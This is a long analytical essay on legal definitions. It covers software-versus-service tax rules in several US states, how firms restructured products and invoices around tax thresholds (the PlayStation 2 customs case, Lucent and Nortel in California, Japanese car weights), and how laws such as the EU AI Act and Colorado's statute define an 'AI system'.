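Leahey would keep the true-object test but add a safe harbour. States would presume that a product remains software if its remote functions are limited to tasks such as checking passwords, installing updates, synchronizing files or modestly improving the product. A state could overcome the presumption by showing that the customer was really buying hosted processing, managed infrastructure or access to an AI model. This is closer to a rebuttable presumption than to a safe harbour, because meeting the conditions would not guarantee that the product is treated as software.

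The Treasury's predominant-character test would probably give the same answers for the simplest and the most dependent versions of the tax program, and leave the same doubt about the one in between. Leahey also decides who must prove the case, which would be a substantial change in Tennessee, where courts presume that a tax assessment is valid and the taxpayer has to disprove it.

One difficulty is that the seller knows how its program divides work between the customer's computer and the remote model, and what customers use, while the state has to ask. Putting the burden on the state could reward sellers that keep poor records, unless the state can also demand the information. Another is that a "modest" improvement is still a matter of degree. The research credit's safe harbour for mixed software includes a figure, 10 per cent of use by outsiders, but Leahey does not propose one.

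Leahey also assumes that the state will want to call the product a service. Tennessee did under its business tax, but the healthcare ruling shows that it wanted the opposite under its sales tax. A presumption in favour of software would therefore help the seller under the business tax and the revenue department under the sales tax. Leahey's reason for keeping some test is more persuasive. Officials could easily apply a rule that taxed every product using remote AI as a cloud service, but that rule would reclassify a desktop program because of one minor feature.

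### Taxing computer services as a group

Some legislatures avoided the question of whether a product was software or a service by taxing both. They then had to specify which services the tax covered.

A 2013 Massachusetts law to finance transport taxed computer system design services, which it defined as "the planning, consulting or designing of computer systems" that integrate hardware, software or communication technologies. It also taxed modifying, integrating, enhancing, installing or configuring standard software. Most states exempted custom programming, so Massachusetts was taxing work that sellers elsewhere had tried to keep untaxed by billing it separately.

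The law passed on July 24, 2013, and the tax began a week later. The Massachusetts Department of Revenue published *Technical Information Release TIR 13-10* (2013) the day after the law passed. The department interpreted the five words about standard software as overlapping descriptions of adapting a program to one customer. It said that training staff and evaluating an existing system for weaknesses might be untaxed, but only if the work was not directly related to a particular project involving the sale of hardware or software.

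A consultant could have found this hard to apply. Examining a company's old network might be untaxed, while planning a new one was taxable. The examination might also become taxable if the company hired the consultant for both and bought new computers as part of the project. The department promised a regulation and more guidance, and asked businesses to explain how the tax would affect their transactions. It was still collecting information about the industry six days before sellers had to start charging customers the tax.

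Massachusetts repealed the tax after 58 days, retroactively to its start date. Maryland had already abandoned a similar tax. Its legislature voted in 2007 to extend the sales tax to computer services from July 2008, but repealed the measure in spring 2008.

Maryland tried again in 2025. The state had a structural deficit of about $3.3 billion, according to Government Technology's *What to Know About Maryland’s Tax on IT and Data Services*, and officials also argued that the market was moving from products to services. Legislators first considered a broader tax on services between businesses, but limited it to technology and data services after companies objected, as Venable's *SALT Alert* (2025) recounts. The 3 per cent tax took effect on July 1, 2025.

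Maryland borrowed its definition from the North American Industry Classification System, a set of codes that statistical agencies use to group businesses by their main activity. The codes it chose cover software publishing, data processing, web hosting, computer systems design and related services. This gave sellers much more detail than Massachusetts had provided, but the codes classify businesses, while the tax applies to individual sales.

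The Comptroller of Maryland's *Technical Bulletin No. 56* (2025) explains that a seller cannot rely on the industry code it reports on its tax return, or on the code a buyer gives a contract, to determine whether it owes the tax. It must compare each service it sells with the code descriptions, using industry standards and common definitions. An accounting firm that sets up a client's computer system could owe the tax on that work even though the firm's own code is for accounting.

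Under Maryland's tax law, software used over the internet was both a digital product, taxed at 6 per cent, and a software publishing service, taxed at 3 per cent. The state resolved the overlap by looking at who uses the software. The tax on a $1,000 subscription is $60 if a person buys it for individual use and $30 if a company buys it for an enterprise computer system. The state can apply this rule without deciding what software is, but the seller has to know what the customer will do with it.

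The Comptroller published the bulletin three weeks before the tax began and updated it on June 29. According to the law firm Gordon Feinblatt's *Maryland Data and IT Sales Tax Update*, the Comptroller did not propose formal regulations until December 26, almost six months after sellers began collecting the tax.

Washington also extended its sales tax to information-technology services and advertising in 2025. It defined the technology services largely by listing examples, such as help-desk support, network support and data entry. The lawsuit described by Avalara (2026), a tax software company, is about advertising, so it is not evidence that businesses could not understand the definition of technology services. Washington taxes both digital and non-digital advertising services but exempts billboards and advertisements on public transport. In August 2026 Avalara suggested that Maryland Tax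 Court rulings on a separate digital advertising tax could make Washington's advertising tax harder to defend.

### Objections to the definition and to the tax

Complaints about a bad definition can be distinguished from complaints about an unpopular tax by asking whether people would still make them if they knew exactly which services the law covered. Consultants would no longer complain that they don't know whether to charge tax, but local firms would still complain that the tax makes them more expensive than competitors in other states.

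Businesses in Massachusetts made both complaints, so its repeal is only partial evidence of a failed definition. The timing suggests that the wording contributed to the repeal, because companies had a week to interpret it and the state was still asking them what they did. But 58 days was too short for courts to produce conflicting decisions or for officials to test a revised rule. Maryland's 2008 repeal is weaker evidence, because no seller had yet had to apply the definition to a sale. The legislature replaced some of the money with a higher income tax on people earning over $1 million, so the repeal seems to have been mainly a decision about who should pay.

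A perfect definition would not resolve the main complaint about Maryland's present tax either. Businesses object to paying tax on inputs, the things they buy to produce something else. In one of the Comptroller's examples, a contractor designing a submarine for the federal government buys computer-aided design work from another firm. The definition is clear enough in this case. The government is exempt from the tax, but the contractor has to pay it because the contractor uses the design work instead of reselling it.

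In March 2026 Maryland's Senate narrowly defeated an attempt to repeal the tax and declined to advance a bill exempting business inputs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Maryland Tech Tax Survives Repeal Efforts at Bill Deadline* (2026). The tax was still in force that May, when the Comptroller of Maryland's *Sales and Use Tax Updates 2026* (2026) set out two changes, neither of which alters the list of taxable services. From July, companies in the same corporate group no longer pay the tax on sales to each other. Massachusetts law had a similar but narrower exception from the start. From January 2027, buyers that use a service in several states will need the Comptroller's permission to calculate Maryland's share of the tax themselves.

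These troubles arose from what the definitions decided as well as from their breadth. The Treasury's definition of a cloud transaction, which includes "other similar resources", is at least as broad as the Massachusetts wording. But a transaction outside that definition still falls into some other tax category, and the Treasury expected little economic effect because companies mostly followed the same principles already. In Massachusetts and Maryland, the definition decided whether sellers had to charge a new tax at all. Vague wording therefore caused much bigger problems there, for sellers who had never collected sales tax on that work before.

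Maryland's tax has also raised much less than the state expected. In March 2026 officials cut their forecast for the fiscal year from $500 million to about $110 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Maryland Slashes IT Services Sales Tax Revenue Expectations* (2026). They had collected about $35 million after two quarters. At the 3 per cent tax rate, that implies about $1.2 billion of taxable sales, compared with almost $17 billion over the full year under the original forecast.

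Some of the shortfall is probably temporary. Maryland does not tax many services provided under contracts signed before July 2025, even if the customer receives and pays for them later. As those contracts end, more sales should become taxable. The forecast rises to about $220 million in the following year, but for later years the state still expects only about half of what it first projected. Old contracts are unlikely to explain a gap that lasts so long. Some sellers may not realize that their services are taxable, buyers may be assigning more of their use to other states, or the original forecast may have been too high. Only confusion among sellers would count against the definition, and we cannot tell from the revenue figures how common it is.

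## How businesses changed products and contracts to fit tax lines

Maryland's revenue figures show how much the tax raised, but not how sellers responded to it. Finding out requires looking at what firms sold, and on what terms, after a rule gave them a reason to change. Critics tend to call any such response "gaming", though the word covers several kinds of conduct.

Some firms and customers respond to a tax line by choosing a different product. If a state taxes only copies of software, a company there might subscribe through a browser instead, and it gets a somewhat different product by doing so. Other firms change the form of a deal but not its substance, as when a seller splits one price into two. A firm misreports when it gives the authorities false facts, for example by invoicing for programming that nobody did.

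The remedies also differ. If customers are switching to a real alternative, the legislature may have to move the line. Anti-avoidance rules are meant for changes of form, and auditors look for false reports.

### A games console that users could program

When Sony launched the PlayStation 2 in Europe in 2000, the EU charged customs duty on video game consoles but not on computers. Pinsent Masons' *PlayStation 2 is a games console not a PC* puts the duty at 2.2 per cent, or about £6.60 a console, which Sony absorbed because sales were disappointing. The rate then fell each year until it reached zero in 2004. Sony estimated that it had overpaid about €50 million by then.

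The tariff defined a computer partly as a machine capable of "being freely programmed in accordance with the requirements of the user". In Europe, Sony sold the console with a demo disc that included YABASIC, a version of the simple programming language BASIC. *Artefact du passé* (2021), from the French technology site CPU, claims that Sony did this to escape the duty. The claim is plausible because adding a small program to a disc costs almost nothing, and Sony cited BASIC when it challenged the customs decision. But CPU also mentions the Net Yaroze, a version of the first PlayStation that came with programming tools. Sony had therefore catered to amateur programmers before, and may have had more than one reason for including YABASIC.

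The official answer changed several times, as recorded in the High Court's *Sony Computer Entertainment Europe Ltd. v Customs and Excise* (2005) and the Court of Appeal's *Sony Computer Entertainment Europe Ltd v Revenue and Customs* (2006).

| Date | Body | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2000 | UK customs | Console, because users could not freely program it |
| June 2001 | UK tribunal | Allowed Sony's appeal by consent; customs then classed it as a computer for the time being |
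| July 2001 | European Commission | Console, because of its main function |
| September 2003 | EU Court of First Instance | Annulled the Commission's regulation, but accepted that the machine could count as a console |
| November 2003 | World customs committee | Console, by 28 votes to 9 |
| October 2004 | UK tribunal | Console from 31 July 2001 |
| July 2005 | High Court | Dismissed Sony's appeal |
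| June 2006 | Court of Appeal | Dismissed Sony's appeal |

Sony demonstrated the machine to a committee of EU customs experts, who later accepted that users could program it freely. UK customs had based its case on the opposite view, so it dropped the case. The experts still classed the machine as a console, because they thought its ability to run programs mattered less than what people bought it for.

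The EU court annulled the resulting regulation over a fault in its reasoning. The Commission had relied on a rule that classifies mixed goods by the material or component that gives them their essential character, but had applied it to a function. The judges still thought it "undeniable" that the machine was mainly for playing games, judging by how Sony sold, presented and configured it. They compared it with pyjamas, which are still pyjamas even if someone could wear them outside bed.

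Reporters disagreed about whether Sony had won. The Register's *EU rejects Sony PS2-is-PC claim* (2003) reported that Sony had lost, while GamesIndustry.biz's *EU court did find that PS2 is a computer* carried the company's statement that it had won. Stanford CIS (2003) published a detailed note partly to clear up the disagreement.

Sony's strongest support was an official explanatory note that excluded any machine meeting the definition of a computer from the console category. The EU court held that such a note could not narrow the tariff itself. In March 2005 the world customs committee deleted the exclusion, so console makers could no longer use it by adding a programming language to their machines.

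In the English courts, Sony stopped arguing that the PlayStation 2 was a computer and argued instead that the annulment had revived the temporary ruling of June 2001. The judges held that customs had revoked that ruling by a separate decision, which remained valid. Sony still benefited, because the tribunal treated the machine as a computer until the end of July 2001 and customs chose not to reclaim the duty it had already repaid.

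A program on a demo disc was enough to meet a technical test but did little to meet a test based on intended use. To pass the second test, Sony would have had to market the machine as a computer and risk losing customers who wanted to play games.

### Installing the software and taking the disk away

Software sellers had an even easier feature to change, the method of delivery. In a "load and leave" delivery, the seller's technician installs a program on the customer's computer and takes the disk or drive away. Because the customer never receives the disk or drive, the sale may escape tax in a state that taxes software only when the seller delivers it on something tangible.

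Breslow traces the spread of the term "load and leave" to the Streamlined agreement, which adopted a definition in 2002. States disagree about whether software delivered this way is taxable. Iowa and Oklahoma tax a standard program when a technician loads it and leaves, but exempt the same program when the customer downloads it. In Missouri, a state commission decided in 2010 that software installed from a USB drive was not taxable, after hearing evidence that a person could not see or touch the software. The state's rule named CD-ROMs and magnetic tape as tangible media, but it also covered "other tangible electronic distribution media", which seems to include USB drives.

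Suppose a standard program costs $100,000 and the state charges 5 per cent tax when the buyer receives a disk. If the state exempts "load and leave", in which a technician installs the program and takes the disk away, the buyer saves $5,000. The computer ends up with the same program either way, so this is one of the clearest examples in software tax of a change in form alone.

Tax may not explain most such deliveries. Breslow notes that sellers had to bring large programs on a physical medium before internet connections were fast enough. Government agencies have sometimes avoided electronic transfer because of security concerns. The later move to downloads also has other explanations, including customers' preference for thin laptops without disk drives. Comparing states that taxed disks with states that did not would help separate these causes, but Breslow's evidence consists of statutes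 and rulings, with no count of deliveries.

States can make it harder for sellers to claim that they delivered software electronically. Georgia presumes that a seller delivered software on a physical medium unless the taxpayer proves otherwise. The invoice, purchase contract or other paperwork usually settles the question, so sellers have to plan their records too.

### Dividing the price

New York, Ohio and Oklahoma, like Alabama, do not tax charges for customizing a canned program if the invoice lists them separately.

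A hypothetical sale shows when a list stops being honest. A hospital pays $1 million for a system in a state that taxes hardware and software at 5 per cent but exempts services.

| Invoice | Hardware | Software | Services | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price | – | – | – | $50,000 |
| Separate prices, as the seller values them | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Same sale, with $100,000 moved to services | $400,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $35,000 |

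The law allows the saving from $50,000 to $40,000, but the further $5,000 depends on whether the new prices are genuine. If the seller has only relabeled part of the hardware price as services, it has misreported the sale. However, the seller might say that it discounts hardware to win contracts and makes its profit on services, as many firms do. An auditor can look up the price of a server, though probably not the price of adapting this system to this hospital.

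Invoice splitting is hard to count because the same invoice may be an accurate record, a rearrangement for tax purposes or a false statement, depending on prices that only the seller knows well.

### California's exemption for licensed technology

California's legislature drew a more valuable tax line within the price of software, apparently without intending to. State law exempts the intangible part of a "technology transfer agreement", which is any agreement in which the holder of a patent or copyright licenses someone "to make and sell a product or to use a process" that the patent or copyright protects. In 2001 the state's supreme court applied the exemption to an artist who lent artwork to customers to reproduce. The artist owed tax on the part of the fee for the physical artwork, but not on the part for the right to copy it.

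Nearly every software seller holds a copyright and grants a licence, so the wording could apply to far more than artists. The California State Assembly's *Life After Lucent* quotes an early warning about the bill that a retailer could label part of a program's price as a sale of intangible property if using the program counted as using a process.

Nortel sold telephone switches to Pacific Bell and licensed the software that ran them, which it shipped on disks, tapes and cartridges. Pacific Bell needed a licence because it had to copy each program into the switch's memory, and Nortel held copyrights and patents on the software. California's tax board had issued a regulation stating that an agreement to transfer prewritten software was not a technology transfer agreement. In Nortel's dispute with the state, an appeals court struck the regulation down in 2011 because the statute used the words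 "any agreement" (The Tax Adviser, *Software and California Sales and Use Tax*, 2011).

The board nevertheless kept taxing Lucent and its former parent AT&T on almost identical sales. Between 1995 and 2000 they had supplied switches to nine telephone companies, which paid about $303 million for the software licences, according to Midpage's *Lucent Technologies, Inc. v. Board of Equalization* (2015). The board wanted about $24.8 million in tax on that part of the price, or roughly 8 per cent.

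The board lost again when the California Court of Appeal (2015) held that tax was due only on the equipment and the installation instructions, not on the software or the rights to copy and use it. The programs were not taxable even though Lucent had delivered them on tapes and discs. Eversheds Sutherland's *Bad Day for California as TTA Sales Tax Exemption for Software* reports that the court also upheld a $2.6 million award for the company's legal fees because it found that the board's position was not "substantially justified". California's supreme court declined to hear the case in January 2016, according to EY's *California Supreme Court denies review in Lucent Technologies case* (2016).

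These sums are far larger than the $471 and $4,095 that banks once fought over, but the cases are weak evidence that firms redesigned their products or contracts. A telephone company needed permission to copy the programs, so the sellers would have granted licences whatever the tax law was. They found a favourable tax distinction that already applied to their contracts. Other sellers had not looked for this distinction or had not trusted it. According to The Tax Adviser, most companies were collecting tax on all their prewritten software before Nortel won.

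After the ruling, the board had to examine software licences one by one, including those for mass-produced programs. Coffill, Merten and Kump (2017), in *Nortel, Lucent, and Taxing Embedded Software in California*, identified the main open question as how to treat embedded software, the code built into a machine. If the exemption covered such code, makers of many computer-controlled machines could try to exclude part of the price from tax.

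California's agencies also chose labels to suit the result. In a corporate tax case that Microsoft won, the state argued that the company's licences to computer makers were tangible property, which would have brought royalties from California customers into the state's tax base. It had earlier treated the licences of Adobe, a Californian company, as intangible, which increased the share of Adobe's income that California could tax. The Tax Adviser's *Software License Held to Be Intangible Property Right* (2013) quotes the appeals court's complaint that the inconsistency suggested "a result-orientated bias".

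### Cars on the favourable side of a threshold

Researchers need data on a whole market to measure how many firms respond to a tax line, which these disputes do not show. The best studies of this kind concern cars. They look for what economists call bunching, the clustering that theory predicts at a threshold.

Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, examined two American policies, the gas guzzler tax and the fuel-economy labels that cars must carry. Both contain notches. For example, if a label prints only whole numbers, a car that gets 29.4 miles per gallon is labeled 29, while one that gets 29.5 is labeled 30. Sallee and Slemrod found that carmakers manipulated their ratings precisely enough to end up just on the better side of a notch.

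Bunching in ratings does not show how a manufacturer reached the number. A small mechanical change that saves a little fuel would look the same in a chart of ratings as a flattering test result for an unchanged car.

Evidence on weight is easier to interpret. Japan's fuel-economy targets for cars drop in steps as weight rises, so a maker can get an easier target for a car just below the next step by adding a few kilograms. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. They sorted the cars into 10-kilogram groups, estimated how many each group would have contained without the steps, and compared that with the actual numbers.

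At each step they found more than twice as many cars as at nearby weights. They estimate that manufacturers made about 10 per cent of models heavier because of the policy, by 110 kilograms on average. When the government introduced a new standard in 2009 with steps at different weights, the clusters of cars moved to the new steps. This is the best evidence that the rule caused the clusters, because a preference for round numbers or particular engine sizes would not explain the move.

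Heavier cars burn more fuel, although the standard was meant to reduce fuel use, and they are more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate the resulting loss to the public at around $1 billion a year, based on the value of lives lost. The manufacturers built different cars rather than misreporting anything or changing only the form.

A threshold can badly distort the products near it while having little effect on the market as a whole. An extra 110 kilograms on a tenth of the models adds about 11 kilograms to the average. The average weight of models in the data rose by 236 kilograms between 2001 and 2013, so most of that increase must have had other causes.

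A single target for every car would have been very expensive for makers of large cars to meet and easy for makers of small ones. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, Japan's weight-based standard did better than a single target, despite the added weight, when companies could not trade credits with one another, and worse when they could. The distortion therefore does not prove that Japan should have set a single target. Weisbach reached much the same conclusion about lines in tax law.

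Firms do not respond to every threshold in this way. Ito and Sallee cite one study in which livestock farms cut back to stay under a size limit for federal regulation. They also cite a study of American air-pollution rules that exempt small firms. The researchers found that companies set up in less regulated counties, but found no evidence that they stayed small to qualify for the exemption. Moving to another county was apparently a better option than staying small.

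### What firms would and would not change

Firms mostly changed features that customers would hardly notice. Few people bought a PlayStation 2 for the programming language on its demo disc, and a company that receives working software has little reason to care whether the technician leaves the disk behind. Customers notice the total on an invoice, but how it is split into separate charges matters mainly to accountants.

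The Japanese cars are a partial exception. The extra 110 kilograms was about 8 per cent of an average model's weight, and it would raise owners' fuel costs for as long as they kept the car. Firms will evidently make substantial changes if the reward is large enough and the changes don't drive buyers away.

The businesses kept their products' main use. Sony kept selling a games machine, even though its marketing helped decide the case against it. Nortel wrote a unique program for each switch, but it relied on the licence its customer needed anyway rather than claiming California's separate exemption for custom software.

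This pattern comes from a small set of cases that, like the court reports, overrepresent disputes. The cases show which methods firms tried when a lot of money was at stake, but not how common those methods were.

The car studies avoid that problem, but their numbers may not apply to software. The Japanese government records the weight of every model, and adding weight costs money, whereas a software seller can quickly reword a contract, so the response in software might be larger. But carmakers employ engineers to design many models around published thresholds, while a small software firm may not know that its state has a rule about disks. A tax agency with access to invoices could learn more by comparing the share of the price that sellers assigned to services before and after a change like Alabama's.

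## Definitions of "AI system" tested on real products

Aspen Digital, a policy group, compared the definitions of AI in existing and proposed laws and found that nearly all of them are based on one of four texts. Drafters often copied the wording in full, even into laws with quite different aims. The choice of text matters because each definition depends on a different fact about the product: what it can do, how it arrives at its output, what people use the output for, or how many kinds of task it can handle.

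### Four families of wording

The oldest of the four definitions is in the US defence act of 2018 and was the first legal definition of AI from Congress. It lists five descriptions, and a system needs to fit only one. One fairly specific description covers systems that learn from experience and improve when exposed to data. Another covers systems that solve tasks requiring "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action". A person uses cognition to add up a column of figures, so this description, read literally, could include a pocket calculator.

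The second family comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In 2019 it defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of "human-defined objectives". Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024), in *How VADER is your AI?*, tested this wording on a collection of examples and found that it covered a thermostat, the mechanical governor of a steam engine and an office dashboard. In 2023 the OECD added "content" to the outputs, changed the objectives to "explicit or implicit" ones and required that the system "infers" how to generate its outputs. Bezerra and colleagues thought the new version was no better at excluding thermostats. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same words as the 2023 version.

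The 2019 wording covers only systems with human-defined objectives. Weitzel, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system that had escaped human control might pursue goals nobody gave it. It would then no longer count as AI, and the law would not apply to the kind of system that most needs regulating. Weitzel thinks the later phrase "explicit or implicit" has the same flaw. The European Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise, since they treat a goal as implicit if an observer can deduce it from the system's behaviour. But Chile and Peru copied the 2019 wording, which does not mention implicit objectives.

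The third family defines a system by its part in decisions. It goes back to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2019. Congress has not passed it, but other drafters have borrowed the approach. Colorado adopted a version in May 2026, when it repealed its earlier AI law, which had used the OECD's wording. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new statute replaces "high-risk" AI systems with "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT) and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. The old law never came into force, so its repeal does not show that the OECD definition was unworkable in practice.

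The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* defines an ADMT as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The statute imposes duties only if the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning one about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* calls such technology a "covered ADMT".

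California's privacy regulations, completed in 2025, define the same term more narrowly, as technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Suppose a loan officer receives a computer's score, understands it, considers the rest of the file and has authority to overrule it. The program is probably a covered ADMT in Colorado if the score has a real influence on the decision, but not an ADMT in California. A lender could take the program outside California's definition by giving its staff a real power of review, without changing the software.

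General-purpose AI is the newest family. The EU began by regulating AI with a limited set of uses, such as recruitment, and added this category after large language models surprised legislators in late 2022. The Act describes a model that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many other products. "Significant" and "wide" are matters of degree, so regulators have turned to training-compute thresholds to make them more definite.

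### Why so much depends on "infers"

The EU's first draft, from April 2021, listed the techniques that made software AI instead of using the word "infers". The list had three groups: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and a third group of statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization. Glauner (2022) objected in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* that any program that computes an average uses a statistical approach, so nearly all software would count as AI.

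National governments removed the third group from their version in late 2022, and the final Act replaced the whole list with the OECD's wording. The first two groups remain in *Recital 12* as examples of techniques that allow a system to infer, but the recital is part of the Act's explanatory preamble and has less authority than the original list. The definition itself now relies on the word "infers" instead of the list.

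The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break the definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little.

| Element | The Commission's interpretation | What it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software, even quantum or biological | No software |
| Varying levels of autonomy | Produces some output that a person has not exactly specified | Fully manual tools |
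| Adaptiveness after deployment | Optional | Nothing |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Goals in the code, or evident from behaviour | Very little |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Uses machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based techniques | Ordinary software |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Very little |
| Influence on environments | Includes digital spaces and data flows | Very little |

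The Commission accepts a system as autonomous even if a person must type in every input, provided the system then generates the output itself. Weitzel shows how easily a system can meet this condition. When a user asks a computer to fill the screen with a picture of a dog, the user chooses the picture, but the computer sets the colour of each of the two million or so pixels on its own.

That leaves inference to separate AI from other software. Weitzel surveyed 100 policy documents and found the idea of inference or reasoning in 31, but none defined "infer". In logic, a system infers when it derives a new statement from ones it already has. A chart for converting cups to litres does this, and so does a sundial, which turns the angle of the sun into the hour. Recital 12 requires inference to go beyond "basic data processing". Weitzel objects that, as Alan Turing showed, a machine able only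 to read, write and move along a paper tape can carry out any computation. A large language model therefore does only basic data processing, in large amounts, so Weitzel considers the EU's standard incoherent.

Turing's result shows only that every program breaks down into simple steps. Programs made of the same steps can still differ in ways that matter to the law, such as whether a person wrote the rule that turns inputs into outputs or a computer derived it from data. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) bases its interpretation on roughly this difference, because the Act requires a system to infer *how* to generate outputs, not merely to generate them.

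Hermanns and colleagues apply their interpretation to a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. A compiler can be enormously complicated, but it is not AI because people wrote its rules. A system that decides asylum claims is AI if its method was learned from data, but not if people wrote the rules for deciding the claims. Hermanns and colleagues also describe a system that uses pure logic to work out a method of deciding claims and then applies that method. It would be AI, but they doubt that such a system could exist, and the logicians they asked informally did not support the idea either. *Recital 12* says that logic-based techniques can make a system AI, but on their interpretation almost no systems may qualify that way.

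A small credit model shows what the test depends on. Logistic regression is a statistical method, decades old, for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event. With invented numbers, a lender might use this formula:

score = −2 + 3 × (debts ÷ yearly income) − 0.1 × years in current job

chance of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

An applicant whose debts equal half a year's income, and who has held the same job for five years, has a score of −2 + 1.5 − 0.5 = −1, which corresponds to a chance of default of about 27 per cent. A computer could have found the numbers −2, 3 and −0.1 by fitting the formula to past loans, or a manager could have chosen them from experience. The code and the applicant's result would be the same either way, but on Hermanns and colleagues' interpretation only the first version is AI, because its rule was derived from data rather than written by a person.

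An inspector with only the program could not tell which version it was. State tax auditors had the same difficulty telling canned software from custom software.

### What the Commission's guidelines exclude

The Commission published draft guidelines in February 2025, when the definition began to apply, and adopted the final version in July. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They exclude four kinds of system from the definition.

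The first is software that speeds up or approximates established optimization methods. Examples are a weather forecast that uses machine learning to imitate the physics of clouds and a satellite network that predicts traffic to share out bandwidth. The second is basic data processing, which includes ordinary spreadsheets, database searches and a dashboard that charts sales without recommending anything. The third is classical heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as a chess program that examines possible moves and scores the positions by a fixed formula. The last is very simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

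These results are mostly sensible, but no single principle explains them. If a system counts as AI because it learned its rules from data, the cloud model should qualify. The Commission leaves it out because it only speeds up an existing calculation. The Commission leaves out simple predictors because of their "performance", while conceding that they may technically use machine learning. It also suggests that long and settled use could indicate that a system does only basic data processing, so the same program could count as AI when it is new and as ordinary software twenty years later.

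The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objected to several of these reasons within days. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) called the point about long use bizarre. It also argued that the guidelines contradict Recital 12 by describing systems that can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. The Commission kept all the disputed passages in the final version.

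The exclusion with the most at stake concerns logistic regression. The guidelines name it as an example of a traditional optimization method, and a lender that uses it could conclude that its credit model is not AI. ICCL argues that the exclusion applies only to software for improving optimization, and that a model for making decisions about people remains covered. This seems the better interpretation, because the Commission distinguishes improving a system's speed from adjusting how it makes decisions. But the lender has a second argument, because the guidelines separately exclude systems that a "basic statistical learning rule" could match. The examples of these are all averages and similarly crude estimates, and it is unclear whether a two-factor credit formula is crude enough to qualify.

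The guidelines are no clearer about rules that people wrote, and a company could cite them to argue either that its software is AI or that it isn't. Early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which apply knowledge that doctors have encoded, count as AI. But the guidelines also mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" and exclude software that follows fixed human-programmed rules. They list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI, then exclude much optimization software a few paragraphs later.

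The Commission ends by warning that no exhaustive list or automatic determination is possible. In Kaplow's terms, the definition looked like a rule but has become closer to a standard, whose content courts will supply later.

### Six products, five definitions

The table below applies five definitions to the same six products. The spreadsheet formula averages a shop's monthly sales. The asylum system applies rules that officials wrote, and the credit model is the version fitted to past loans. The last product, a desktop tax program that sends ambiguous entries to a remote AI model, comes from Leahey's simplest example. Most of the answers come from reading the definitions, not from rulings by a court or regulator.

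| Product | US defence act, 2018 | EU draft, 2021 | EU AI Act | Colorado covered ADMT | EU general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula | Arguable | Yes | No | No | No |
| Compiler | Arguable | Arguable | No | No | No |
| Hand-written asylum rules | Probably | Yes | Disputed | Arguable | No |
| Logistic regression for credit | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on use | The model inside it |
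| Tax program calling a remote model | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably not | The remote model, not the program |

The EU's change of wording did what Glauner wanted for the spreadsheet and probably for the compiler. But it also made it uncertain whether the Act covers the asylum and credit systems, the two products in the table that make important decisions about people. The 2021 draft clearly covered both. Hermanns and colleagues cite the legal scholar Krönke, who argues that the Act should cover complex rule-based systems because they can be as opaque as learned ones. An asylum seeker may find a refusal produced by a thousand interacting rules as hard to understand as one from a neural network.

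Colorado's definition avoids this problem because it does not mention technique. It covers both versions of the credit formula if they materially influence lending decisions. The asylum system is harder to place, but mainly for reasons unrelated to technology. Asylum is a federal matter that a state law would not govern, and it may not count as an essential government service. The same kind of rules would fit easily if applied to a state benefit.

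Colorado still needed some exclusions, including spam filters, firewalls, spell-checkers, databases and spreadsheets, according to PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026). These resemble the EU's discarded list of techniques, except that they name what the law excludes rather than what it covers.

A drawback of Colorado's approach is that a product has no fixed classification. The statute doesn't cover a chatbot that suggests recipes, but it does cover the same chatbot if an employer uses it to rank job applicants and relies on the ranking. A developer therefore has to know something about its customers. Sellers in Maryland face a similar problem because the tax on a subscription depends on whether the buyer will use it personally or in a company's systems.

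In one respect, the tax program is easier to classify under the AI Act than under a sales tax, because it does not matter where the model runs. Hermanns and colleagues explain that a product built on somebody else's general-purpose model is normally an AI system in its own right. But the definition has no exception for minor features. A single call to a remote model could make an old desktop program an AI system, although its maker might argue that only the new feature is one. Leahey objected to tax rules that would reclassify a whole program in this way. That objection is weaker under the AI Act, because reclassification would usually bring few obligations or none.

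### When people try to sort real systems

In 2018, New York City set up a task force to recommend rules for the automated decision systems that city agencies used. The law creating it covered computerized algorithms that make decisions or help people make them, and city officials worried that this would include calculators and spreadsheets. The task force reported in late 2019 without having agreed on which systems the term covered. It had started from a definition based on decisions rather than technique, so leaving out technique does not guarantee agreement. Colorado's later statute lists the decisions that matter and the tools it excludes, while the task force had neither list.

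In a 2023 study, appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, tested a different part of the EU's law by trying to decide whether each of 106 AI systems used in companies would be high-risk under the draft Act. It classified 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as not, and could not classify the other 40 per cent. The sample was not random and the text has since changed, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. But they show that "high-risk" was at least as hard to apply as "AI system", because everyone involved already accepted that all 106 products were AI.

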